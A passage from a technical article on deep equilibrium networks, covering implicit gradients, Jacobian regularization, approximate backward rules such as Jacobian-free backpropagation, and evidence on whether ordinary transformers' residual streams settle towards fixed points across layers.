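Multiplying the second equation by $I - J$ gives $u^\top = u^\top J + \partial\ell/\partial z^*$, so $u$ is the fixed point of a linear map, and any of the solvers above can find it. Each step requires the product of a vector with $J$, which standard automatic differentiation software computes by backpropagating through one application of $f$, without writing out the matrix. In the 2019 experiments the backward solver needed far fewer steps than the forward solver, which Bai and colleagues attribute mainly to the backward equation being linear.

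The formula also explains the saving in memory. Backpropagation through a stack of repeated steps has to multiply the Jacobians at $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ and so on, so it must store all these states or compute them again. The implicit gradient contains only quantities at $z^*$. Once the forward solver has finished, the program can discard every earlier state, and training uses the memory of a single application of $f$ whether the solver took 5 steps or 500. (The computing time still grows with the number of steps.)

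However, the solver itself uses memory. Bai and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that Broyden's method stores more vectors with each step, and Anderson acceleration stores past states. The solver still needs this memory when the trained model is in use, whereas an ordinary network no longer needs to store the outputs of its earlier layers.

The derivation also assumes that $z^*$ is a fixed point. Suppose the solver for the scalar map starts at 0 and stops after two passes, at 1.5. The formula then gives $2 \times 1.5 = 3$, but the derivative of the fixed point is 4, and the derivative of the returned value, $x(1 + a)$, is 1. Stopping early can therefore produce a gradient that matches neither the fixed point's derivative nor that of the value the solver returned.

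### The language models of 2019

Bai and colleagues tested the method on WikiText-103, a collection of more than 100 million words from Wikipedia. The measure was perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which the model is still undecided at each position, so lower is better. For comparison they used TrellisNet and Transformer-XL, a transformer that can also attend to the preceding stretch of text:

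| Model | Parameters | Test perplexity | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL, 18 layers | 110M | 23.6 | 9.0 GB |
| DEQ transformer | 110M | 23.2 | 3.7 GB |
| Small Transformer-XL, 16 tied layers | 138M | 34.9 | 6.8 GB |
| Small DEQ transformer | 138M | 32.4 | 1.1 GB |
| TrellisNet, 70 tied layers | 180M | 29.2 | 24.7 GB |
| DEQ TrellisNet | 180M | 29.0 | 3.3 GB |

(The small models have more parameters in total because most of theirs are in the word embeddings, the table of vectors that represent words. The memory figures leave the embeddings out and come from a separate benchmark with a common text length and batch size.)

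The small transformers give the cleanest test of what equilibrium adds, since both have tied weights and about 4.5 million parameters outside the embeddings. The DEQ improved perplexity by 2.5 and used about a sixth of the memory. The larger models seem equally good. The gap in perplexity is only 0.4 at 110 million parameters, and it shrank to 0.1 in the 2021 paper by Bai and colleagues, which reports 24.0 for a DEQ transformer of 98 million parameters and 24.1 for the 18-layer Transformer-XL.

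Gradient checkpointing also saves memory, with less extra computation than a DEQ. It stores only some of the states and recomputes the others during the backward pass. It reduced the 70-layer TrellisNet's memory use from 24.7 GB to 5.2 GB with the same perplexity, so the DEQ's memory advantage over a well-implemented stack was a factor of about 1.6, compared with 7.5 without checkpointing.

The DEQ took 2.82 times as long to train as the 18-layer transformer and 1.76 times as long to run. Compared with the 70-layer TrellisNet, the factors were 2.40 and 1.64. In 2019, these DEQs were the largest practical applications of implicit layers that Bai and colleagues knew of, and they showed that root-finding could work inside a real language model. They did not match the best results of the day. The largest Transformer-XL, with 257 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 18.7, but Bai and colleagues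 trained no DEQ of that size.

### Why the solver needs more steps as training proceeds

The number of Broyden steps in these models rose gradually during training. Bai and colleagues suggested that training was increasing the norm of the Jacobian, which measures how much the update map can magnify a difference. In 2021, they described the growth as common to all earlier work on DEQs, including monotone networks, whose solver is guaranteed to converge. By the end of training, a model could need more than three times as many steps as at the start.

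Their intuition is that training favours "deeper" networks. If the spectral radius is 0.5, ten passes shrink the initial error to about a thousandth of its size, so the model behaves like a stack of about ten layers. At 0.99, about 90% of the error remains after ten passes, and hundreds of passes affect the result. The loss does not penalize the second kind of model for being slow to solve.

*Gradient flow for deep equilibrium single-index models* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) explains why training a linear model doesn't push an eigenvalue to 1, where the implicit gradient breaks down. In the simplest case, the update map is $f(z, x) = az + bx$, and the task is to reproduce the function $cx$ for some number $c$. The fixed point is $bx/(1 - a)$, so every pair of weights on the line $b = c(1 - a)$ solves the task perfectly, except $a = 1$, $b = 0$. With those weights, $f$ returns every state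 unchanged, so every $z$ satisfies $z = f(z, x)$ and the equation doesn't determine an output.

The derivatives of the fixed point with respect to the two weights are

$$\frac{\partial z^*}{\partial b} = \frac{x}{1 - a}, \qquad \frac{\partial z^*}{\partial a} = \frac{bx}{(1 - a)^2}.$$

For every input, the derivative with respect to $a$ is $b/(1 - a)$ times the derivative with respect to $b$. Gradient descent therefore always changes the two weights in this proportion. In the limit of very small steps, this means that $b\,db = (1 - a)\,da$, and integrating both sides gives a conservation law:

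$$b^2 + (1 - a)^2 = \text{constant}.$$

The weights move along a circle around the useless model, so they can't reach it. They also can't cross the line $a = 1$ elsewhere on the circle, because $b$ is not zero there. The output and the loss would become infinite as the weights approached the line, and gradient descent with very small steps never increases the loss. With finite steps the weights drift slightly outwards from the circle, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that small enough steps still lead to a perfect solution.

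Under the same law, the number of solver steps can grow while the model stays well-conditioned in this sense. If the target is $10x$ and both weights start at zero, the circle has radius 1, and training ends where it meets the line of perfect solutions, at $a \approx 0.90$ and $b \approx 0.995$. Plain iteration reaches the fixed point in one pass at the start of training, but by the end it needs about 66 passes to reduce the error by a factor of a thousand. The weights $a = 0$ and $b = 10$ would compute the same function in one pass, but training from zero does not reach them because they are on a different circle.

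A later revision of the paper extends the law to states with many dimensions, where $a$ and $b$ become matrices. For a single nonlinear neuron, Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove convergence only from starting weights near the target. They also cite earlier proofs of convergence to a global optimum, by Kawaguchi for a linear model constrained to stay well-posed, and by Ling and colleagues for layers much wider than the number of training examples. None of these results covers the transformers of 2019, for which the evidence that an eigenvalue doesn't reach 1 is that training usually worked.

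Training did not always work. When Bai and colleagues removed the layer normalization at the end of the transformer block in 2021, the model diverged after about 25,000 training steps. Without weight normalization, which separates the length of a weight vector from its direction, the solver collapsed at around 18,000 training steps. The usual precaution was to limit the number of solver steps, but as the fixed point became harder to find, the solver stopped further from it and the gradients became very noisy. The transformer often diverged when trained with fewer than 20 solver steps.

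### Jacobian regularization

In the linear example, a model that converged quickly and one that converged slowly computed the same function. Jacobian regularization encourages faster convergence by adding a penalty on large slopes to the loss. Penalizing the spectral radius of the Jacobian $J$ directly would take too much computation, so Bai and colleagues penalize its Frobenius norm, $\|J\|_F$. This norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $J$, and it is never smaller than the spectral radius.

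A random vector is enough to estimate this norm. Let the entries of $\epsilon$ be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The $j$-th entry of $\epsilon^\top J$ is then a random sum with variance $\sum_i J_{ij}^2$, so the expected squared length of $\epsilon^\top J$ is $\|J\|_F^2$. The training loss becomes

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell + \gamma\,\frac{\|\epsilon^\top J\|^2}{d},$$

where $d$ is the size of the state and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. One random vector per example is sufficient, so the penalty costs about as much as one additional step of the backward solver.

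To see the effect, Bai and colleagues fitted a DEQ with 200 parameters and a one-dimensional state to a curve, with $\gamma$ at 0, 2 and 4. All three models learned nearly the same fixed points. With the penalty, the update map was flatter around them, and plain iteration converged much faster. The results on larger tasks, with the number of evaluations of $f$ in brackets, were:

| Task and model | No penalty | No penalty, stopped early | With penalty |
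|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, DEQ transformer (perplexity) | 24.0 (30) | 29.2 (12) | 24.9 (12) |
| CIFAR-10, multiscale DEQ (accuracy) | 93.6% (17) | 89.1% (6) | 93.1% (6) |
| ImageNet, small multiscale DEQ (accuracy) | 75.4% (27) | not reported | 74.5% (14) |
| ImageNet, large multiscale DEQ (accuracy) | 77.5% (30) | not reported | 76.8% (15) |

The early-stopping column matters most because it separates the effect of regularization from the effect of stopping early. With the same 12 evaluations, the unregularized transformer's perplexity was 4.3 points higher than the regularized one's. Regularization also cut the transformer's training time from 3.1 to 1.5 times that of Transformer-XL. With the penalty, the variant without the final layer normalization reached a perplexity of 24.5 instead of diverging. The regularized model used about 30% more training memory than the unregularized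 DEQ, but still about 45% less than Transformer-XL.

In every row, the regularized model is slightly worse than the unregularized one at its full number of evaluations. Too strong a penalty restricts the model, so Bai and colleagues had to balance it against the main loss. They applied it only at randomly chosen training steps and increased its strength or frequency over time. Weight decay, a more common regularizer that penalizes large weights, didn't help. With weight decay of one millionth, the transformer began to diverge after 50,000 steps.

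The penalty also doesn't guarantee that plain iteration will converge. Because it averages over the whole state, a Jacobian with one eigenvalue of 2 and 109,999 eigenvalues of zero could have a penalty close to zero, even though plain iteration would move away from the fixed point. In measurements over the first 100,000 training steps on WikiText-103, the spectral radius stayed under control, but Bai and colleagues say that the method only alleviates the growing instability.

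Some slowness is also unavoidable. If one application of $f$ lets each pixel depend on a 5 by 5 neighbourhood, information travels at most two pixels per pass. Six passes of plain iteration therefore move it at most 12 pixels, in an image that may be 1,024 pixels wide. A strong penalty can force such a model to converge in six passes, but only by making each pixel's output independent of most of the image.

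### Cheaper gradients

Another way to save time is to leave the forward pass alone and approximate the gradient. When the spectral radius of $J$ is below one, the inverse in the implicit gradient equals an infinite sum, called the Neumann series:

$$(I - J)^{-1} = I + J + J^2 + J^3 + \cdots$$

Each term has a plain meaning. Changing a weight changes the output of $f$ directly, which is the first term. The changed output goes back into $f$ and changes the next output, which is the second term, and so on around the loop. For the scalar map with $a = 0.5$ and $x = 1$, the approximations are:

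| Terms kept | Gradient of $z^*$ with respect to $a$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.996 |
| all | 4 |

With a single weight, keeping one term here gives a step that has the right sign but is too small. With many weights and a large state, leaving out terms also changes the direction of the step, because $J$ magnifies some directions more than others.

Jacobian-free backpropagation (JFB) keeps only the first term. The program runs the solver without recording operations for the backward pass, applies $f$ once more to the result, this time recording, and backpropagates through that one application. Wu Fung and colleagues prove that the resulting step reduces the loss, if it is small enough, under two main assumptions. The update map must be a contraction with some factor $\gamma$ (not the penalty strength above), and the largest eigenvalue of $M^\top M$ must be at most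 $1/\gamma$ times the smallest, where $M$ is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the largest eigenvalue can exceed the smallest by only 11%, which seems unlikely in a real network. Wu Fung and colleagues didn't enforce the eigenvalue condition and found that training worked anyway.

They compared JFB with implicit differentiation on three image datasets:

| Dataset | Seconds per epoch, implicit | Seconds per epoch, JFB | Accuracy, implicit | Accuracy, JFB |
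|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.4 | 17.6 | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | 92.8 | 36.9 | 90.1% | 94.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 530.9 | 146.6 | 87.9% | 93.7% |

JFB's higher accuracies come from an uneven comparison with the exact method. Only the networks trained with JFB contained batch normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the whole batch. The linear solver for the implicit gradient didn't converge with batch normalization, so Wu Fung and colleagues removed it from the other networks, and they didn't tune the settings for those networks. The table is better evidence that JFB is faster, and that it can train architectures on which the exact method fails, than that leaving out the missing terms improves accuracy.

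Phantom gradients are a compromise between one term and all of them. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, start from the solver's answer, take $k$ more steps of the form

$$z \leftarrow \lambda f(z, x) + (1 - \lambda)z,$$

and backpropagate through these steps only. A second version keeps the first $k$ terms of the corresponding Neumann series at $z^*$. More steps make the gradient more accurate. A smaller $\lambda$ makes it less accurate for the same $k$: in the scalar example, five terms give 3.875 with $\lambda = 1$ and about 3.05 with $\lambda = 0.5$. In exchange, mixing in the old state keeps the approximate inverse from magnifying some directions far more than others. Geng and colleagues suspected that the exact inverse could itself destabilize training for this reason.

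They also give a condition under which an approximate gradient still points uphill on the loss, so that stepping against it reduces the loss. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of $\partial f/\partial\theta$, which measures how unevenly the weights affect the output. If a matrix $D$ replaces the inverse, the condition is

$$\|D(I - J) - I\| < 1/\kappa^2.$$

For the first $m$ terms of the undamped series, $D(I - J) = I - J^m$, so the condition becomes $\|J^m\| < 1/\kappa^2$. If each multiplication by $J$ shrinks vectors by only a tenth and $\kappa$ is 10, this bound may require 44 terms. The condition is sufficient but evidently far from necessary, since short approximations worked well for Geng and colleagues. They reported total training 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast as with the exact gradient and, on ImageNet, backward passes 12 times as fast and better accuracy.

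Keeping more terms is not always safer. For the linear model $az + bx$, Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that keeping $m$ terms multiplies the exact gradient of the loss by $1 - a^m$. When $a$ is −1, this factor is 2 for one or three terms but zero for two. Their example has the target $x$ and starts at $a = 0$ and $b = \sqrt{8}$, on a circle of radius 3. The perfect solution on this circle has $a \approx -1.12$, so $a$ has to pass through −1 during training. With two terms, the updates shrink to zero as $a$ approaches −1, and the model never learns the target. Training succeeds with one term, with three terms, and with two terms when $\lambda = 0.5$. All versions used the exact fixed point, so the backward approximation alone caused the failure.

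The revised paper also compares the rules on a small multiscale DEQ for CIFAR-10, with at most 22 Broyden steps in the forward pass. The residual in the table is relative to the size of the output of $f$:

| Backward rule | Test accuracy | Forward residual |
|---|---|---|
| One term (JFB) | 81.6% | 0.016 |
| Two terms | 83.0% | 0.036 |
| Three terms | 60.0% | 0.93 |
| Two terms, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 71.9% | 1.15 |
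| Phantom gradient, five steps, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 85.3% | 0.12 |

Each row is a single training run, and the runs differ in more than the backward rule. In the two worst runs, the forward solver ended far from a fixed point, so poor gradients may have led to weights that made a fixed point hard to find, which then made later gradients worse.

To separate the two effects, Dandapanthula and Ramdas took trained weights, solved for the fixed point accurately, and compared single updates made with the same step size. In five such comparisons, the error of the two-term gradient was 74% to 95% of the size of the exact gradient, and that of the three-term gradient was 91% to 149%. Adding a term can increase the error if the powers of $J$ have not yet begun to shrink. Despite its larger error, the three-term update reduced the loss in this model by 17% to 25% more than the two-term update did. Part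 of this difference may be due to gradient length, because the same step size moves the weights further when the gradient is longer.

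## Whether ordinary deep networks approach fixed points across their layers

The models discussed so far output a fixed point by definition. An ordinary deep network applies each of its layers once and stops, and its training does not require the state to settle. Whether it settles anyway depends on the definition of settling. Every feedforward network computes a fixed point in one sense, but the evidence so far is mostly against settling in the sense that would be informative about trained networks.

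### The fixed point that every stack has

For a network of three layers, the slot construction from the first section gives the map

$$F(z_1, z_2, z_3) = \big(\phi(W_1 x),\ \phi(W_2 z_1),\ \phi(W_3 z_2)\big).$$

The only fixed point of $F$ is the list of states from the ordinary forward pass. Suppose each state is a single number, φ is ReLU, the input is 1 and every weight is 3. Repeated sweeps of $F$ from two different starts give:

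| Sweep | From (0, 0, 0) | From (100, −50, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 300, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 9, 0) | (3, 9, 900) |
| 3 | (3, 9, 27) | (3, 9, 27) |
| 4 | (3, 9, 27) | (3, 9, 27) |

Three sweeps are always enough because the Jacobian of $F$ is nilpotent, which means that some power of it is zero. If $a$ and $b$ stand for the derivatives of the second and third layers, then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ a & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & b & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ ba & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^3 = 0.$$

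The values of $a$ and $b$ change from state to state, but the zeros stay in the same positions, so the product of any three such Jacobians is zero. By the chain rule, the derivative of three successive sweeps is zero everywhere, so their result can't depend on the starting state.

This tells us nothing about the layers of one forward pass. The fixed-point residual of $F$ measures whether each slot agrees with the slot before it, not whether successive layers have similar states. In the example the residual reaches zero while the state triples at every layer, from 3 to 9 to 27. The layers may even have different widths, in which case the difference between two successive states isn't defined. Since the construction works for every feedforward network, it can't separate networks that settle with depth from networks that don't. (It also makes trouble for any definition of optimization that counts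 whatever settles from many starts.)

Bai and colleagues used the same device to show that stacking equilibrium layers adds no representational power. Let the first layer have the update map $f$ and the fixed point $z^* = f(z^*, x)$. The second layer takes $z^*$ as its input and solves $y^* = v(y^*, z^*)$. Now combine the two maps into one:

$$\Gamma(z, y; x) = \big(f(z, x),\ v(y, z)\big).$$

A fixed point of $\Gamma$ satisfies both equations, so its second part is the output of the stack. Repeating the argument turns any finite stack of equilibrium layers into a single layer whose state is as wide as all of theirs combined. The Jacobian of $\Gamma$ has a block of zeros in its upper right corner, so its eigenvalues are those of the two layers' Jacobians. If both layers' fixed points attract nearby states under plain iteration, so does the combined one. The theorem is about which functions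 a model can represent, and it assumes that the layers are already equilibrium layers.

### Three signs of settling, and how each can mislead

To learn more, we have to examine a single forward pass. In a residual network, layer $l$ adds an update $F_l(h_l)$ to the running state $h_l$, called the "residual stream" in a transformer. When each layer has its own weights, there is no single map whose fixed point the state could approach, but we can still look for three signs of settling: the updates may shrink with depth, applying the same layer a second time may change little, or the state may return to its original path after being perturbed.

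The last two signs can appear in a network whose state never settles. Suppose layer $l$ replaces any number it receives with $l$. The states are then 1, 2, 3 and so on. Yet applying a layer a second time changes nothing, and any displacement disappears at the next layer. Each layer attracts the state to a fixed point, but that point differs from layer to layer. A layer that leaves every state unchanged also passes the repetition test, though it attracts none of them.

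Shrinking updates don't guarantee that the state converges, either. If the updates have lengths 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, all in the same direction, the state has moved about 4.1 units after 32 layers and 7.5 after 1,000, and the distance grows without limit as layers are added.

More often, though, the trouble comes from how researchers measure the change. Most current transformers are pre-norm: each layer normalizes the copy of the state that it reads but adds its output to the original, so the state can keep growing. *All Routes Lead to Collapse* (2026) notes that the Kimi Team, a group of AI developers, reported that this growth forces later layers to produce ever larger outputs to remain influential.

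Growth of this kind affects cosine similarity, a common measure that is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Imagine a stream in which update number $k$ has length $k$ and is always perpendicular to the current state:

| Updates so far | Length of the state | Length of the next update | Cosine between the state and the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 0.74 |
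| 16 | 38.7 | 17 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 299 | 65 | 0.98 |

The cosine climbs towards 1 and suggests convergence, while the distance covered per layer grows from 5 to 65.

Only the direction of the state seems to matter in a pre-norm transformer, because every layer, and usually the final read-out, normalizes the state before using it. A direction that had stopped changing would therefore be a kind of fixed point. But a cosine near 1 between the states at neighbouring layers doesn't show that the direction has stopped changing. A cosine of 0.985 corresponds to a turn of 10 degrees, and nine such turns in the same plane add up to 90 degrees.

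### How far the layers of trained networks move the state

The best evidence comes from the weight-tied networks of 2019, whose activations tended towards a fixed point, with oscillation in the transformer. Bai and colleagues saw this at depths they rarely used in practice, where about 60 layers was typical. Unlike ordinary networks, these networks used the same weights in every layer and received the input again at each pass, so the result doesn't by itself show that ordinary networks approach fixed points.

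Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, measured the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 32 layers and a state of 4,096 numbers per token. Each layer has an attention step followed by an MLP, a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. They recorded the stream before each of these steps, at the last token of 1,000 Wikipedia passages. The cosine between successive snapshots rose with depth, but the distance between them stayed roughly constant in the early layers and then grew, most steeply in the last third of the network. This matches the pattern in the table above, and the stream is not settling when judged by distance.

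They also plotted individual entries of the state against their rate of change from step to step. The resulting paths circled about 10.7 times on average and often spiralled outwards, whereas a path approaching an attracting fixed point would spiral inwards.

The steps are also large compared with the state. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, tested the prediction that each layer of a 36-layer Qwen model leaves the state unchanged. On questions from five exam subjects, the average error was 0.245 of the state's length, so on average a layer changes the state by about a quarter of its length.

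Kayal and Dashti's main experiment comes close to testing whether an ordinary network behaves as if its weights were tied. For each subject they fitted a single linear map and used it to predict the next state at every layer. This gave an error of 0.190, about 22% lower than the average error of 0.245 from predicting no change. They describe the layers as nearly linear because the map explains about 99% of the variance in the interior of the network. But they compute variance explained as one minus the squared error, so predicting no change would already score about 94%.

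The fit was much worse at both ends of the network. The explained variance dropped to 0.73 for the last layer, and all seven Qwen and Llama models in the study had a similar profile. The last layer therefore changes the state differently from the interior layers, although the final normalization may account for part of this difference if the recorded state includes it.

The directions of the updates are also evidence against a common target. If every layer moved the state part of the way towards the same point, all the updates would be parallel. *Loop-$\mu$P* (2026) compared the updates in a trained 48-layer transformer whose layers had separate weights. The updates had low similarity overall and aligned only with those of nearby layers, whereas the updates of looped models stayed partly aligned across almost all passes.

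The model's prediction may stabilize earlier than its state. The logit lens, a standard tool for studying this, applies the final read-out to the state at an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) used it on Pythia language models of several sizes and found that the predictions converged between 61% and 90% of the way through the layers. Rare tokens took longer than common ones, by 0.4 layers in the smallest model and 7 layers in the largest. So the last 10% to 39% of the layers seem to change the prediction little. A stable prediction doesn't imply that the state has reached a fixed point, because the read-out can ignore directions in which the state is still changing. Also, if convergence here means agreement with the final prediction, as is usual with this method, the last layer agrees by definition.

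*Relevant and Irrelevant* (2026) makes the opposite claim for residual stacks of MLPs without attention. After one or two layers, it reports, the change between layers is close to zero, and the representations stay on a plateau. It describes the stack as one repeated layer, in which a displacement $\epsilon_0$ from the plateau becomes

$$\epsilon_n = (I + M)^n\,\epsilon_0$$

after $n$ steps, where $M$ is the Jacobian of the residual branch. The plateau is stable if $|1 + \mu| < 1$ for every eigenvalue μ of $M$. For a real eigenvalue this means a value between −2 and 0, so each layer has to push a displaced state back, but not by more than twice the displacement.

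The paper infers from the plateau that trained networks meet this condition in every direction, which seems too strong. Layers that do nothing also produce a plateau, but then every μ is zero, $|1 + \mu|$ equals one, and nothing pushes a displaced state back. The paper also tracks change through a kernel, usually a table of similarities between the states for different inputs. Such a table stays the same if a layer rotates all the states together. The plateau may be real, but testing whether the state is stable would require displacing it.

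### What happens after a displacement

Fernando and Guitchounts displaced the state in Llama. They found the two directions in which the recorded states varied most and laid a grid, typically 10 points by 10, over the plane spanned by those directions. At a chosen layer, they replaced the state with one of the grid points and followed it for the next 12 steps (six layers). They used one prompt for this experiment, a line of dialogue from the film *2001*.

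When Fernando and Guitchounts displaced states at layers 7, 15 and 23, the states returned close to their original path. States displaced at layer 0 often ended far from it, and those displaced at layer 31 deviated even more. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the network may correct deviations from its path. The result at layer 31 is only weak evidence against this, since hardly any layers remain in which the state could recover.

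The recovery in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that there is an attracting fixed point. Each grid point specifies two coordinates and sets the rest to an average, so replacing a state with one erases nearly all the state's information. The experiment then checked the return only in the plane of those two coordinates. The states also return to a path along which they keep moving, increasingly fast, much as they do in the network that outputs 1, 2, 3. Fernando and Guitchounts caution that such large jumps may not reflect how the model responds to subtler changes.

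*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) used a gentler method, adding a vector to a language model's residual stream and comparing the result with an undisturbed run. Over the following layers, the cosine between the two runs returned towards 1. Growth of the state alone could produce this, even if the disturbance didn't shrink. If the state and the added vector both have length 1 and are perpendicular, the cosine between the two runs starts at 0.71. If later layers then add the same vector of length 9 to both runs, in the direction of the original state, the cosine rises to 0.995, although the difference between the runs hasn't changed.

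The second measurement in that paper is more convincing. The disturbance's component along the added vector decayed exponentially with depth. Growth of the state doesn't explain this decay unless the measure divides by the state's length. However, a layer can also remove a disturbance from one direction by rotating it into another, and measurements of the Jacobians of Llama's layers show that they rotate the state a good deal.

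### The Jacobians of a whole stack

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the exact Jacobian of every layer in three language models, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They averaged each layer's Jacobian over 1,000 text samples and computed the eigenvalues of the average. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which represent rotation combined with stretching or shrinking. Every layer also had eigenvalues with an absolute value above one. Their share was lowest in Llama's layers 5 to 19, where it was still 17% to 30%.

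In a network with tied weights, one such eigenvalue at the fixed point is enough to make it repel nearby states. When the layers differ, the eigenvalues of single layers settle nothing. One layer might double the first coordinate and divide the second by ten, and the next might do the reverse. Each has an eigenvalue of 2, but together they shrink every displacement to a fifth. The opposite also happens:

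$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 10 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 100.25 & 5 \\ 5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices on the left have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so applying either one repeatedly would eventually shrink any displacement toward zero. But alternating them magnifies some displacements about a hundredfold with every pair of layers.

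The important quantity is therefore the product of all the Jacobians, which Fernando and Guitchounts describe by its effective rank. A matrix that magnifies $k$ directions equally and removes all the others has an effective rank of $k$. The effective rank was about 436 out of a possible 4,096 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for all 32 layers together, so a small change at the input affects the final state almost entirely through about seven directions. Training produces most of this narrowing. In OLMo, the effective rank for all the layers together was about 326 before training and 42 after it.

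A low effective rank does not by itself show convergence, because effective rank only compares how much a matrix stretches different directions. A matrix that magnifies one direction a hundredfold and leaves a few others unchanged has an effective rank close to 1, yet it shrinks nothing. Magnification seems to play a large part in these models. Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, which corresponds to the 10 in the corner of the matrices above. Deleting the remainder from every layer raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4 and lowered the total magnification of the stack by several orders of magnitude. The trained layers thus make the final state very sensitive to changes in a few directions, instead of returning it to one point.

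Some caution is necessary with these numbers because Fernando and Guitchounts passed each last token through the layers on its own, so attention had only one position to read from. The Jacobians therefore leave out how a change at one position affects another, which is a large part of what a transformer does. Averaging over samples can also distort the eigenvalues. For example, averaging a rotation to the left with an equal rotation to the right gives a matrix that shrinks every vector, though neither rotation shrinks any vector.

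Vacher (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks as Iterated Function Systems and a Generalization Bound*, looks for a weaker kind of equilibrium, a distribution of states that stays the same from layer to layer while individual states keep moving. An iterated function system is a collection of maps with a rule for choosing one of them at each step. A residual block with ReLU fits this description because it computes

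$$x + B\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + b) + c,$$

and each set of active hidden units turns this formula into a different linear map plus a constant. For a transformer, Vacher lets each token pick one position to read from, with the attention weights as probabilities. The actual attention output is then the average over these random choices.

If the maps contract on average, repeating the block leads to the same distribution of states from any starting state. But Vacher assumes this contraction, and the residual connection makes it hard to achieve. Suppose the state has $d$ entries and fewer than $d$ hidden units are active. Then at least one direction of change in the state has no effect on the active units, and the block leaves two nearby states that differ only in that direction as far apart as before. A block that repeats indefinitely and contracts everywhere would need at least $d$ active units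 at every state. The theorem also covers only one repeated block, not a stack of different ones, and Vacher notes that there is no general guarantee of this kind for trained transformers.

### Residual networks and differential equations

If neighbouring layers computed almost the same function, the tests above would be easier to interpret, because a fixed point of one layer would nearly be a fixed point of the next. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, examined when this smoothness in depth exists. They consider networks of $N$ layers of the form

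$$h_{n+1} = h_n + \frac{1}{N} f(h_n, \theta_n),$$

where $\theta_n$ are the weights of layer $n$. This is also the simplest numerical method for solving a differential equation from time 0 to time 1, with $f$ as the velocity. One might expect a deep network to follow the equation closely, since its steps are so short.

Short steps alone don't ensure that a network approximates a differential equation with continuously changing weights. Suppose each of $N$ layers adds $f/N$, where $f = \theta^2$, and the weight $\theta$ alternates between 1 and −1. Each layer then adds $1/N$, so the network adds 1 in total. In the differential equation, the weight has to pass through all the values between −1 and 1 between layers. If it changes linearly, $\theta^2$ averages 1/3, so the equation adds only 1/3, and the gap of 2/3 is the same whether the network has 10 layers or 10,000.

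Sander and colleagues prove that gradient descent keeps the weights smooth if $f$ is linear in the state, the initial loss is small, and the weights of neighbouring layers initially differ by at most a constant times $1/N$. The network then approaches a differential equation as it gets deeper, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. They don't prove this for nonlinear layers.

If a network closely follows a differential equation, running its layers backwards from the final state should recover the earlier states, so training doesn't need to store them. This provides a practical test. The recovery failed when ResNet-101, a standard image network with 101 layers, was trained on ImageNet. It worked for very deep networks that were first trained with tied weights and then trained with weights that could differ between layers, which also improved test accuracy. Ordinary training thus doesn't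 seem to produce enough smoothness across layers by itself, at least at that depth.

Like a neural ODE, a network that follows a differential equation perfectly need not settle to a fixed point. Its updates can also be small by design, because of the factor $1/N$. In a network of 1,000 layers, each update is a thousandth of $f$, but the state can still move as far as in a network of ten layers.

### Clusters in idealized self-attention

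Separate theoretical work on simplified models of attention does predict fixed points. Each token's new vector is partly an average of the vectors it attends to, and averaging tends to make vectors more alike. Repeated attention can therefore pull all the tokens towards a single vector, an effect called rank collapse.

Gao, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention*, study a version with no learned weights. Each of $N$ tokens is a vector of fixed length with $N$ entries. At every step, a token moves part of the way towards a weighted average of the other tokens and then returns to its fixed length:

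$$x_i \leftarrow \text{rescale}\Big[(1 - \gamma)\,x_i + \gamma \sum_{j \ne i} A_{ij}\,x_j\Big].$$

The attention weight $A_{ij}$ is larger when tokens $i$ and $j$ point in more similar directions, and a number β sets how sharply the weights concentrate on the most similar tokens.

If the tokens form clusters whose members all point the same way and attend only to each other, the average each token receives equals the token itself, so no token moves. Attention to other clusters is never exactly zero, but it vanishes as $N$ grows if the clusters are all clearly separated. In that limit there are very many clustered fixed points, ranging from a few large clusters to many small ones. They attract nearby states in the sense that a token moved slightly away from its cluster returns to it. Rotating a whole cluster, however, produces a neighbouring fixed point, and the system does not tend to return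 from it.

When the tokens start as random vectors, the outcome depends on β, which controls how sharp the attention is. With diffuse attention, all the tokens collapse into nearly one direction. With sharper attention, one large cluster forms alongside many small ones, and with very sharp attention, only small clusters form.

For a finite number of tokens, the small clusters slowly drift together and merge. Gao and colleagues estimate that they survive for a number of steps proportional to

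$$\frac{1}{\gamma N}\exp\big(\beta\sqrt{N}\,\Delta\big),$$

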